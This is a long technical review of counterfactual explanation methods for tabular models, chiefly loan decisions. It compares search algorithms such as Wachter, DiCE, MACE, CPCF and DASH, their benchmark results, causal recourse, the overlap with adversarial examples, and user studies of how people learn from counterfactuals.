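In CARLA's results on the Adult dataset, Wachter and colleagues' method found no counterfactual for half of the people whom the neural network classified unfavourably. DiCE and six other methods found one for every person, so it would have been false to tell the people in that half that no change would have helped them. On the logistic regression, Wachter and colleagues' method succeeded for everyone and took 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 15.72 seconds on the neural network. The longer average probably reflects failed searches that ran until they hit a limit.

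Gu and colleagues also attribute some of the weaknesses of gradient-based search for counterfactuals for groups to non-convex losses. Using smooth models on the German Credit data, they measured how far a group's predictions remained from the desired ones. The gradient-based solver scored 0.52 and their own method, which tries several candidate changes at each step and keeps the best, scored 0.10 (lower is better). They think such differences arise partly because the gradient-based solver follows a single path. The evidence is mixed, because the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap and the gradient-based solver came closer to the target on another credit dataset, scoring 0.14 against 0.19.

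### Numbers against categories

The search has to compare a higher income and a different housing status on one scale. With a MAD of £10,000, an extra £5,000 of income has a distance of 0.5. The DiCE paper gives a change from renting to owning a distance of 1 by convention. If either change would be enough for approval, the search selects the higher income. If the MAD were £4,000, the same raise would have a distance of 1.25, and the search would select the change of housing. The spread of other people's incomes would therefore determine which option the applicant hears about, although it has little to do with what she can change.

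Panagiotou and colleagues tested whether existing methods favour one kind of feature. They took 1,000 people with unfavourable predictions from each of five datasets, four about finance and one the Adult census data. The percentages in the table are averages over the datasets, and the last two columns include only valid counterfactuals.

| Method | Valid counterfactuals | Numerical features changed | Categorical features changed |
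|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 92% | 100% | None (fixed by the software) |
| DiCE | 93% | 85% | 18% |
| TABCF | 99% | 83% | 39% |

The last figure for TABCF, the researchers' own method, is an average of their results for the individual datasets. The 27 per cent in their summary doesn't match those results.

The clearest evidence comes from applying DiCE to the Adult data, which have four numerical and eight categorical features. DiCE changed 78 per cent of the numerical features but only 2 per cent of the categorical ones, so numerical features made up 94 per cent of its changes. Yet the categorical features did influence the model. According to SHAP, education and occupation raised the predictions for some people, while capital gains and losses did so only at their highest values. Panagiotou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to rounding after every step combined with the penalty on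 the one-hot columns. If so, the fault lies in the search and not just in the choice of scale.

The figures for Wachter and colleagues' method are weaker evidence of such a bias, because the software kept every category at its original value. In 2017 the researchers had instead run a separate search for each value of race. The 100 per cent figure for numerical features may also partly reflect tiny leftover changes, because the measure counts any difference, however small.

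TABCF reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. It searches in a compressed representation of the data and uses the Gumbel-softmax to turn the result back into categories. On Adult, it changed 54 per cent of the numerical features and 33 per cent of the categorical ones. On the other four datasets, it changed between 86 and 99 per cent of the numerical features.

The search also needs a rule for how many pounds of income should count as much as a new occupation, which better rounding can't provide. Mothilal and colleagues thought the ideal solution was an interactive tool where people enter their own preferences, and offered the 0-to-1 scaling only as a sensible default.

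### Results across many datasets

The papers that introduced these methods tested them on only one to four datasets each, according to *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data* (Mazzine and Martens, 2021). That study compared ten algorithms on 22 datasets, using neural networks with one hidden layer. It included DiCE's gradient-based search but not Wachter and colleagues' method.

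No algorithm was best overall. CADEX, which also follows gradients, found counterfactuals most often, succeeding in 90 per cent of 3,925 cases, so gradient-based search can work fairly well on small, smooth models. Its success rate was nearly 99 per cent on datasets with only categorical features, but this may not mean that it handles categories well. The success rates count every altered row that changes the decision, even an impossible one such as a person with two blood types. Mazzine and Martens don't list CADEX among the methods that enforce one-hot encoding, so it may owe part of its success to such rows. Growing Spheres, which samples random points at increasing distances from the person's data, returned much closer counterfactuals than CADEX, with an average straight-line distance of 0.75 against 4.3.

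In a benchmark published in July 2026, Furman and colleagues also found no overall winner. Wachter and colleagues' method was fast and produced close counterfactuals, but these could lie in regions with few real cases. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features.

Wachter and colleagues' method looked strongest when the model predicted a number instead of a class. It was about nine times as fast as CEARM, the only other method in that comparison, and its counterfactuals were more plausible. Neither rounding nor a flattened probability curve can interfere here, because the datasets contain no categorical features and the models don't convert their scores into probabilities. Even so, when Furman and colleagues asked for an increase of 20 per cent of the target's range, both methods missed the requested value by about 10 per cent of the range on average, or half of the increase.

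All three benchmarks used neural networks or linear models, so their success rates don't apply to tree ensembles, on which gradient-based search can't run without a workaround. The two 2021 benchmarks also predate much of the current software. The DiCE package now samples at random by default, so "DiCE" in a recent table may refer to a different search method from the one Mothilal and colleagues published in 2020.

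## What can replace gradient search?

A lender that uses a random forest needs a search method that doesn't depend on gradients. A lender with a neural network may also want a method that handles categorical features properly, or one that can prove no closer counterfactual exists. The alternatives differ in how much access to the model they need, what they guarantee and how long they take.

### Trial and error

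The simplest approach is to alter the application, run the model on it and check the decision. The three gradient-free options in the DiCE package all do this, so they work with any model.

Random sampling finds valid counterfactuals easily, but it can take many draws to find a close one. Suppose a random forest refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and would approve her from £35,000, and the search draws incomes evenly between £0 and £200,000. The approved draws average £117,500. The lowest of ten approved draws would be about £50,000 on average, and the lowest of a hundred about £36,600. DiCE's random option picks among the valid edits at random, so it doesn't look for the lowest income.

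A genetic search gets closer by building on its earlier attempts:

1. Create a population of altered applications.
2. Run the model on each one, and score it by the decision and by its distance from the original.
3. Discard the worst.
4. Combine pairs of the survivors, taking some features from each, and change a few values at random.
5. Repeat until the scores stop improving.

For example, one candidate might raise the applicant's income to £38,000 but needlessly change her occupation, while another keeps her occupation but raises her income to £50,000. Combining the first candidate's income with the second's occupation gives a better counterfactual than either. Gu and colleagues' method for groups can also use a genetic algorithm. It keeps the current data among the candidates in every round, so no round can make the result worse, though the search may still not find the best answer.

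DiCE's third option, like the What-If Tool, looks up the most similar past case with the desired decision, so it needs a table of past cases as well as the model's predictions. DiCE searches the table with a KD-tree, an index that repeatedly splits the data by one feature at a time to avoid comparing every row. The counterfactuals are real cases, but they can be far from the applicant. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, compared the nearest real case with the nearest possible counterfactual for random forests. The nearest possible one was on average 82 per cent closer on the Adult census data and 97 per cent on credit card data. On COMPAS it was only 6 per cent closer, probably because COMPAS has five features and already contains most of their possible combinations.

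A method called NICE shortens the distance by copying values from the nearest approved case into the application, one feature at a time, until the decision changes. If that case has an income of £38,000 and a smaller debt, copying the income alone may be enough. The result would still be £38,000 even if £35,000 were enough, because NICE can only copy values from the case it found.

### Proving that nothing closer exists

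Exact solvers need the whole model, meaning every threshold in a tree ensemble or every weight in a neural network. But they can prove that a counterfactual is the closest one, or that none exists under the user's rules.

Karimi and colleagues' method, MACE, translates the model into a logical formula. A decision tree becomes a set of rules, one for each route from the top to a final group. MACE can also translate a neural network built from ReLU units. Each unit becomes a statement that either its input is at least zero and its output equals the input, or its input is negative and its output is zero.

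MACE then adds a limit on the distance and gives the formula to a satisfiability solver. This program either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Suppose income is the model's only feature, incomes run from £0 to £200,000, and the applicant needs £5,000 more. MACE starts with a limit of half the range and keeps halving the gap between the smallest limit that worked and the largest that failed:

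| Limits on the change in income, in order | Is there a counterfactual? |
|---|---|
| £100,000, £50,000, £25,000, £12,500, £6,250 | Yes |
| £3,125, £4,688 | No |
| £5,469, £5,078 | Yes |
| £4,883 | No |

After these ten runs, MACE has found a counterfactual with an income of at most £35,078 and proved that a raise of £4,883 would not be enough. Seven more runs would make the answer about a hundred times as precise.

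The proofs can take a long time. At the precision in this example, MACE averaged between 9 and 69 seconds for random forests, depending on the dataset and distance measure. For a small neural network with two hidden layers of ten units, the averages ranged from 79 seconds to nine and a half hours.

Solvers designed for tree ensembles are faster. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) extend the integer programs used for linear models. For each level of each tree, a yes-or-no variable records whether the counterfactual goes left or right. A forest of 100 trees with five levels needs 500 of these, whereas using one variable for each final group could require 3,200. Other constraints ensure that a single application fits all the routes, so its income can't be above £35,000 in one tree and below £30,000 in another.

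*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* introduces a solver called CPCF, which simplifies the problem further. If a forest tests income only at £20,000, £35,000 and £60,000, it treats all incomes between two neighbouring thresholds alike. The solver therefore needs to consider only four income bands, and it scores each one by the distance to its nearest edge.

On forests of 100 trees that average their probabilities, CPCF's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for Parmentier and Vidal's program. Both almost always proved their answer optimal within the 15-minute limit. When each tree casts a single vote, a MaxSAT solver, which uses only yes-or-no logic, was usually fastest. Requiring the counterfactual to pass a test that screens out unusual cases raised CPCF's median times to between 9 and 43 seconds.

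### How far the faster methods fall short

Comparing a faster search with a proven optimum shows how much the search overstates the necessary change. According to *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, heuristics (searches without a guarantee) for tree ensembles regularly miss the optimum by a factor of more than ten. For the applicant who needs £5,000 more, a tenfold error would mean advice to earn £50,000 more. The error can also vary between applicants, so that one gets nearly the smallest change that would work and another gets a far larger change than necessary.

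*DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence for neural networks. With distance measured as the sum of the changes, exact solvers proved the smallest possible distance in 1,071 cases. Wachter and colleagues' method came within 5 per cent of it in 77 per cent of these cases, but its worst counterfactual was 87 times as far away as necessary. It came within 5 per cent in 99 per cent of cases on Give Me Some Credit, which has only numerical features, but in only 43 per cent on Adult, which has eight categorical features in this version. Its median counterfactual on Adult was about 2.6 times as far away as necessary.

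The closest counterfactual isn't always the best explanation. A very precise solver may find that a few extra dollars would have changed the decision. Karimi and colleagues warn that this could make people distrust the explanation, but they attribute such a small difference to the classifier's decision boundary rather than to the solver. The result may be more useful to a developer checking the model than to an applicant.

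Exact solvers also become less practical as networks get deeper. Pal and colleagues gave one solver 60 seconds per case on networks with 64 units per layer. It proved the optimum in 95 per cent of cases at depth two, 47 per cent at depth four and 32 per cent at depth eight. It also proved that four of the cases had no counterfactual under the rules, which no heuristic could have done.

### Searching with a model of the data

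A generative model learns what real rows of data look like, so a search that uses one is less likely to produce an odd combination of features. Some methods compress each row into a short code, search among the codes and convert the result back. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data*, object that the conversion adds uncertainty and makes it hard to keep features such as age fixed. They change the features directly and use the codes only to judge whether a row resembles the desired class.

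The same three researchers' tabular diffusion method, TDCE, uses a network trained to remove noise from rows of data. It produces a counterfactual as follows:

1. Add noise to the applicant's data. Numbers receive random errors, while categories drift towards equal shares. With three housing categories and a noise level of 0.1, for example, "rent" changes from 1, 0, 0 to about 0.93, 0.03, 0.03.
2. Use the network to remove a little of the noise.
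3. Push the result towards the desired decision using the classifier's gradient. For numerical features, a second push keeps the result close to the applicant's own data.
4. Replace any fixed features with equally noisy copies of the applicant's real values, so that the other features develop around them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, then restore the exact values of the fixed features and choose the category with the largest share.

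For categories, the push adds a multiple of the gradient to the logarithm of each share. If the shares are 0.6 for renting and 0.4 for owning, and the push adds 1 more to owning's logarithm than to renting's, owning's share rises to 0.4e/(0.6 + 0.4e), or about 0.64. TDCE uses the Gumbel-softmax to keep the shares adjustable and lowers the temperature gradually.

Unlike DiCoFlex, TDCE still needs a differentiable classifier, so it doesn't solve the problem for random forests.

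Zhang and colleagues compared TDCE with six other methods on four datasets. Between 94 and 99 per cent of its counterfactuals were valid, compared with 57 to 73 per cent for Wachter and colleagues' method. TDCE's counterfactuals were also further from the original data, with an average squared distance of 0.59 against 0.34 on Lending Club and 0.85 against 0.27 on Adult. Once trained, TDCE took at most half a second to generate counterfactuals for 100 people.

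In the Lending Club experiment, the classifier relied mostly on a credit score, and the other methods tended to ignore the length of the loan. TDCE's counterfactuals matched the mix of 36- and 60-month loans in the desired class, which the researchers count as a strength. But if the length of the loan hardly affects the decision, an applicant may be told to change it for no reason. None of the four datasets had more than three categorical features, so the experiments give little evidence of how TDCE performs on data with many.

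### Directional search with DASH

Pal and colleagues published their own method, DASH, in October 2026. It uses gradients to choose promising applications, then runs the model on each one to see whether it would be approved. It works only for ReLU networks and needs their weights.

1. **Change one feature at a time.** From the weights, DASH calculates the fastest rate at which each numerical feature could change the score. In the two-feature loan model, the applicant is 0.2 short and each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.04, so she needs at least £5,000 more. In a neural network the real effect is often smaller, so DASH also tries 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the minimum, as well as the ends of the permitted range. It switches categories completely and never tests a mixture.
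2. **Change several features together.** DASH selects up to 16 promising applications that the model still refuses. It uses the gradient at each one to estimate the direction and distance to the decision boundary, and tries shorter and longer steps. A ReLU network is a weighted sum within each region of the data, so the estimate is exact if the step stays within one region.
3. **Start again from the real application.** DASH tries the same directions from the applicant's own data, which can give a shorter route than continuing from an altered application.
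4. **Keep the best candidates.** It ranks the refused applications by their distance so far plus the estimated distance remaining. Up to 16 go into the next round, and there are at most ten rounds.
5. **Trim the result.** It moves the numerical features of the best approved application back towards their original values for as long as the model still approves.

Pal and colleagues tested every method on 9,000 queries, which covered four tabular datasets, five network depths, three training runs, 50 people per network and three distance measures. The table compares DASH with five of its nine heuristic rivals. "Best known" means the closest valid counterfactual that any of the ten methods found. The column for proven optima covers the 1,071 cases described above.

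| Method | Valid | Within 5% of best known | Within 5% of proven optimum | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.4% | 94.6% | 99.0% | 0.061 |
| PGD-bisect | 93.6% | 41.1% | 30.7% | 0.298 |
| Wachter | 93.0% | 37.5% | 76.8% | 1.583 |
| NICE | 98.9% | 14.6% | 21.3% | 0.023 |
| Growing Spheres | 74.1% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 0.014 |
| DiCE | 94.5% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 0.001 |

PGD-bisect adapts a technique for fooling classifiers. It follows gradients within a fixed distance of the original, then looks for the smallest distance that changes the decision. Growing Spheres reached the desired decision for everyone in the Adult data, but only 46 per cent of its counterfactuals were valid applications that obeyed the rules. Many of the others failed because the method doesn't repair categories.

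The comparison with proven optima is stronger evidence for DASH than the comparison with "best known" distances, because DASH itself often found those distances. But exact solvers finish more often on shallow networks, so the cases with proven optima are probably easier than average. Pal and colleagues also wrote their own versions of all the rival methods, and they did not measure diversity, which is DiCE's main purpose.

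When DASH and a rival method, FAB, both found a valid counterfactual, FAB's was often closer to the original input. Only 33 per cent of FAB's counterfactuals were valid, but the researchers had not given FAB the rules about which features could change. DASH's advantage over FAB therefore comes largely from following those rules.

DASH also performs less well on data without categorical features. On images of handwritten digits, FAB came within 5 per cent of the best known distance in at least 97 per cent of cases, while DASH did so in 45 to 61 per cent.

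### Choosing a method

| Model and access | Suitable method | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, predictions only | Random or genetic search | None on distance; the user can check validity | Many model runs |
| Any model, predictions and past cases | Nearest example or NICE | None on distance | A fast lookup, but access to other people's data |
| Tree ensemble, full access | Exact solver such as CPCF | Closest counterfactual, or proof that none exists | Usually seconds |
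| Small ReLU network, full access | Exact solver | The same, if it finishes | Seconds to hours |
| Larger ReLU network, full access | DASH | Valid if it returns a result; no proof of distance | Usually under a second |
| Differentiable model, gradients and training data | Tabular diffusion | None, but results tend to resemble real data | Training first, then milliseconds per person |

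## Are the suggested changes realistic, and do they help people?

The closest counterfactual may not describe anyone who exists, even if a solver has proved that it is the closest. PGD-bisect, one of the methods in the DASH comparison, adapts a technique for fooling classifiers. If the same kind of search can both explain a model and cause it to make mistakes, the nearest point across the decision boundary may be a quirk of the model and useless to an applicant.

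### The overlap with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, changes too faint to see make an image classifier put a picture in a different class. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that researchers were already computing counterfactuals for deep networks in the form of adversarial examples. The DeepFool attack, for instance, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the class a model assigns to it, which they describe as "a counterfactual by a different name".

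They suspected that such images fool the classifier because they lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that whether a search's result comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original data. But their formula measures only the gap to the target score and the distance from the original data, so it does not favour realistic results.

Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out how similar the two kinds of search are. When the model's score is a weighted sum, DeepFool reaches the decision boundary in one step:

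change in each feature = −score × weight of that feature / sum of all the squared weights

In the two-feature loan model, the weights are 0.04 for income and −0.10 for debt, so their squares sum to 0.0116. The applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £4,000 has a score of −0.2. DeepFool would raise her income by 0.2 × 0.04/0.0116, or about £700, and cut her debt by 0.2 × 0.10/0.0116, or about £1,700. The result, an income of £30,700 and a debt of £2,300, is the same counterfactual that Wachter and colleagues' search gives with unweighted Euclidean distance.

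Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that this match holds for all weighted sums if both methods use straight-line distance and go all the way to the boundary. A neural network often behaves roughly like a weighted sum close to a given input, so they expected similar results for neural networks. They also derive a limit on how far apart the two methods' answers can be when the settings differ. The limit is tighter for people whose scores are already near the target.

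They then tested this on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and compared the rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. For neural networks on Adult and COMPAS, the average correlation between Wachter and colleagues' method and two gradient-based attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97. Two methods that use a generative model to stay close to realistic data, C-CHVAE for explanations and another for attacks, had correlations of 0.98 and 1.00 with each other. Correlations between a gradient-based method and a generative one were lower, between 0.63 and 0.74. The similarity of the rankings therefore depended more on how the methods search than on whether they were designed for explanations or attacks.

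The experiments made a match more likely because they used straight-line distance and allowed every feature to change. With the distance Wachter and colleagues recommend, the loan search would change only income, while DeepFool would still change both features. Wachter and colleagues had themselves noted that most attacks spread small changes over many variables.

Counterfactual explanations can be true even though adversarial attacks use the same search method. If the model approves the altered application, those figures would have been enough. An attack succeeds only if the model's new answer is wrong, whereas approving someone who earns £35,000 may be correct. Neither search checks whether the new answer is right, so a lender that issues counterfactuals doesn't know which of them rely on the model's mistakes.

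Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and look for the difference in what the altered inputs mean. They conclude that good explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent. A list of altered pixels would mean nothing to most people. Tabular data have an advantage because the columns already have names, and a lender can easily put "£700 more income" into words, although a change that is easy to read can still be unrealistic.

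### Approvals with no real customers behind them

A model gives an output for every possible input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. A random forest may therefore contain a small pocket of approvals surrounded by refusals, with no real approved customer inside. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual in such a pocket "unjustified". A counterfactual is justified if it can be changed gradually into a real case that the model correctly places in the desired class, without the decision switching on the way. They worry, for example, about a physician relying on an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases.

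Their test looks for pockets around one person at a time:

1. Find the nearest real case that the model correctly places in the desired class. Its distance from the person sets the radius of the search.
2. Draw many random points within that radius and keep those that receive the desired decision.
3. Link points that lie close together. Any group that includes the real case is justified.
4. Search further out, one layer at a time, to see whether the remaining groups connect to other real cases. Groups that never do are unjustified.

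Such pockets were common. With a random forest trained on recidivism data, 81 per cent of the people tested had at least one nearby, and on average 27 per cent of the points with the desired decision were unjustified. On Boston housing data, 63 per cent of cases had a pocket nearby with a random forest, but only 29 per cent did with a support vector classifier, which has a smoother decision boundary.

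Laugel and colleagues also ran three search methods on the riskiest cases, where more than a quarter of the nearby points were unjustified. On the recidivism data, between 94 and 98 per cent of the counterfactuals were justified, so search methods seem to produce unjustified ones less often there than random sampling would. The lowest figure, 63 per cent, came from a small dataset about iris flowers. The three methods included Growing Spheres but not DiCE or Wachter and colleagues' search, so the study doesn't show how often those two produce unjustified counterfactuals.

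A counterfactual can also pass this test and still be implausible. Counterfactuals for a logistic regression model are never unjustified, because all of the model's approvals lie in one connected region. The model could still approve a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment, and that counterfactual would count as justified.

A developer would want to know about a pocket because it reveals a fault in the model. An applicant who managed to get into one would receive the loan, but only if the lender still used the same model.

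### When one change causes another

Suppose the loan applicant learns that an income of £35,000 would have been enough. She finds a job that pays that much, but she can't reach it by bus, so she borrows £3,000 to buy a car. Her debt is now £7,000 and her score is 1.4 − 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. She has done what the explanation suggested, but her score is now lower than the −0.2 she had when the lender refused her.

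The explanation was still correct, because it assumed that her debt would stay at £4,000. Karimi and colleagues show that making the changes in the nearest counterfactual reliably produces it only if none of the changed features affects another feature. Otherwise she would also have to keep the affected features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible. In their example, a farming team wants a better rice harvest and can choose only where to plant. A counterfactual might recommend a higher field, but if the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the predicted harvest might not improve.

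Side effects can also help. In their example of the home-seeker with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, savings out of a raise made a salary of $85,000 enough. To find such answers, Karimi and colleagues search for the cheapest action instead of the closest altered input. They need a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. Here the equation is that the balance equals 30 per cent of salary plus an amount particular to the person. The calculation has three steps:

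1. **Work out what is particular to this person.** Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the other $2,500 of the balance has some other source.
2. **Apply the action.** Set the salary to $85,000.
3. **Recalculate everything that depends on it.** Thirty per cent of $85,000 is $25,500, and adding the $2,500 gives a balance of $28,000.

The lender's total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough. Adding $5,000 to the balance instead would give a counterfactual closer to the original data, since only one feature would change. But Karimi and colleagues measure the size of the person's action relative to each feature's range, and on this measure the raise is about half as large as the addition to the balance.

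They also tried the method on four features from the German Credit data. The model classified a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The nearest counterfactual was the same man at 38. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the actions taken from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal method's recommendations with logistic regression, and 65 per cent more with a decision tree.

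These savings depend on the causal equations, which the researchers estimated by linear regression. They didn't observe any customers to see whether a smaller loan shortens the repayment period by two months. Still, the example shows that rules that only mark features as changeable or fixed miss features that change indirectly. The customer couldn't choose the repayment period, but it changed with the loan amount, which he could choose. Similarly, people can't set their credit score directly but can raise it by paying off debts.

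Karimi and colleagues also allow actions that add to a feature without cutting its link to the others. For example, someone who borrows money from family to increase her bank balance will presumably keep saving part of her salary, and a causal model that fixed the balance at the new figure would wrongly leave out those savings.

### How far the 2017 reply reaches

Wachter and colleagues reply that people checking their records for mistakes don't need a causal model. This works well for a simple typing error. If a clerk entered an applicant's income as £30,000 instead of £35,000, correcting the figure doesn't change her job, her debts or anything else about her. She only needs to know whether the lender would have approved her with the right figure, and she can find out if the lender's model is run again.

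Counterfactuals that change as few features as possible are less useful for finding errors in an applicant's data when several errors have one cause. If a lender calculates a ratio of debt to income, for example, a wrong income also makes the ratio wrong. A lender that has mixed up two customers may have errors in every column. In either case, the counterfactual could lead the applicant to one error and leave the rest unnoticed.

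Wachter and colleagues' stronger reason for leaving out causal models is that accurate ones are difficult to build. Karimi and colleagues' method requires the causal model's full equations and assumes that no unmeasured factor influences two features at once. A lender with twenty features would struggle to meet those conditions, and a wrong causal model would also give wrong advice.

But the original advice isn't reliable just because better advice is hard to find. The 2017 paper named three aims for explanations: helping people understand a decision, contest it, and change their circumstances to get a better result. The argument about errors covers only the first two. For the third, Wachter and colleagues suggest varying related features together, such as income and career, to keep the counterfactual realistic. This still requires some causal knowledge, because someone has to know which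 features are related.

The promise they proposed, that a lender would honour the terms of a counterfactual, could fill part of the gap. It would have helped the applicant with the car only if the lender had agreed to ignore her new debt, and a cautious lender might refuse.

### The model's decision and the real outcome

Smith (2023), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, tested DiCE against a known causal structure. He simulated data loosely based on university students, with features such as age, grades and whether the student had a bursary. Because he wrote the equations behind the data, he could calculate what would happen to a student whose features changed. He trained a model on the data, used DiCE to generate counterfactuals that reversed the model's predictions, and put them through the same three steps that Karimi and colleagues use. In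 30 per cent of cases, the equations did not give the outcome that DiCE's counterfactual was supposed to produce.

In one of the simulations, an earlier grade affected a later grade, and only the later one directly affected the result. In another, one grade was a by-product of another grade that affected the result. A model trained on either dataset can use both grades for prediction. But changing the earlier grade would affect the result only through the later one, and changing the by-product alone would not affect it.

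The test used only 30 examples, so the figure of 30 per cent is very uncertain. Smith also calculated whether the student would actually pass, whereas a counterfactual explanation is only meant to show what would change the model's prediction. That prediction may be all that matters to a loan applicant, because the lender acts on it, but a better prediction doesn't help a student or a patient unless the real outcome improves too.

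### DiCE's causal filter

Mothilal and colleagues use a much simpler form of causal knowledge. The user lists pairs of features in which one affects the other, and the program discards any counterfactual that changes the cause without changing the effect. On the Adult data, they tried the rules that a higher level of education must come with a higher age and that nobody can move to a lower level of education.

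Nearly 80 per cent of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the person's education, and more than a third of these broke one of the rules, mostly by recommending a higher degree without making the person any older. The problem was worse for people who already had a master's degree, a doctorate or a professional degree, to whom DiCE often recommended a lower degree. According to the paper's text, as many as half of all the counterfactuals for this group did this, while according to the chart's caption, almost half of the changes in education were infeasible.

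The filter catches some impossible advice, but its rules are loose. One example in the paper is a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education who works in a service job. DiCE returned four counterfactuals that would lead the model to predict a high income:

| Education | Age | Other changes | Result of the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree | 65 | Married, male | Kept |
| Doctorate | 34 | Self-employed | Kept |
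| Unchanged | 47 | Married, white-collar job, shorter hours | Kept |
| Professional school | 22 | Married, longer hours | Discarded |

The rules discard only the last counterfactual, because her education rises while her age stays the same. They keep the version in which she is a 65-year-old married man, though a user could rule that out by holding gender fixed. The rules also don't check how much her age increases, so a doctorate that took one month would pass. A stricter rule could require a minimum number of years for each degree, but someone would have to write such a rule for every pair of related features.

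### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues argue that the usefulness of counterfactual explanations depends on assumptions that their supporters rarely defend. They criticize the lists of principal reasons that American lenders must give on similar grounds.

The most basic assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that each feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" could mean finding a new job, asking for a raise or working more hours. A new job resets the length of employment, while waiting for a raise increases it. If longer employment also improves the applicant's score in the lender's model, someone who waits may need a smaller raise than the one in the explanation. The time an action takes also matters. A person might qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in her job. If getting the raise would take six months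 of gruelling work, she might as well wait. Someone who needs credit immediately would do better to change jobs if she can start a better-paid one tomorrow.

Counterfactual methods also assume that features can be put on a common scale using the data. In one lender's data, a year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income, while in another's it might be equivalent to $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, although neither figure reflects how hard the changes are for her. Barocas and colleagues would prefer a scale based on how much money, effort or time a change actually takes, but they point out that this varies from person to person.

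Even if a method measured perfectly how hard each change would be, telling a person only about the easiest one could mislead her. She may come to believe that the refusal was within her control when it depended mostly on something like her race, which would make it harder for her to judge whether to contest the decision.

The advice can also conflict with the rest of a person's life. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay because a lender's model rewards long employment. A higher income, though, has benefits far beyond the loan, so raising it may be the better choice even when another change would be easier. An applicant told only to earn more and owe less may not know that length of employment also counts, and might lose the loan by changing jobs.

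Barocas and colleagues list three things people tend to assume about the model. The first is that it stays the same while the applicant makes the change, although lenders routinely retrain their models. The second is that moving in the recommended direction always helps. A model might favour people who have been in their job for two to four years but penalise those who have stayed for five or more, so an applicant could wait too long. The third is that there are only two outcomes. In practice a lender also sets an interest rate, and a borrower who follows the explanation may qualify only for an expensive loan that she doesn't want. She might need to make quite different changes to get a cheaper one.

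Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. A lender could state which features must stay the same, restrict its model so that a higher income never counts against an applicant, and calculate a counterfactual for a particular interest rate. Fitting the advice to a person's circumstances is much harder. The lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, and Barocas and colleagues describe collecting all this information as a privacy disaster. People share similar details with lawyers, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in their clients' interests.

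An interactive tool like *GAM Coach* avoids some of this by letting applicants say which changes would be hard. Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can state all the relevant constraints in advance. Letting applicants reject a suggestion and ask for another would reduce this problem, but each new suggestion reveals a little more of the lender's model.

### What people learn from counterfactuals

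Because people naturally think about what might have been, researchers have often assumed that counterfactual explanations are easy to understand. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) cites a review in which only about one in three studies of these explanations included user tests, and those tests often had too few participants or other weaknesses. User tests also measure different things, such as whether a person likes an explanation, can predict the model's next decision, or can get a better decision, and a good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the next.

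Kuhl and colleagues tested whether plausible counterfactuals help people more than the closest ones. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a game called Alien Zoo. Players fed a group of aliens combinations of five plants to try to make the group grow. They didn't know that growth depended on plant 2, and only when it was combined with a little of plant 4 or a lot of plant 5. The other two plants had no effect.

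Each player went through six blocks of two feeding rounds. After every block, the game showed what they could have fed the aliens for a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual to their own choice, while the other saw one from the model's training data, which the researchers treated as plausible. The researchers had trained the model on only a small sample of the possible combinations so that the two kinds of feedback would differ.

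Kuhl and colleagues expected plausible counterfactuals to work better than the closest ones, because they would teach players what the data looked like. But players who saw the plausible ones learned less. The two groups did not differ in how useful or understandable they found the explanations, so a survey alone would not have revealed the effect.

The researchers suggest that people may find a counterfactual more plausible when it resembles what they actually did, whether or not it appears in the data. Another, simpler reason may be that a small change is more likely to single out the plant that mattered, while a complete example from the data may differ in several plants at once.

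The study is good evidence that small changes help teach people how a model behaves, but it provides much less evidence about advice that people have to carry out in real life. The researchers chose an imaginary setting so that nobody had any relevant knowledge, which also meant that no combination of plants could look absurd. A loan applicant would notice at once if an explanation required her to be younger, so the result doesn't show that lenders can ignore plausibility. Players could also change any plant immediately and without effort, so they could always try the closest counterfactual.

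In a controlled study reported in *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), people understood explanations about categories more readily than explanations about continuous quantities. The 127 volunteers had to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Some explanations were counterfactual and others stated the cause of a decision, as older rule-based programs did. The researchers measured how accurate the predictions were, and separately asked the volunteers how satisfied they were with the explanations and how much they trusted them.

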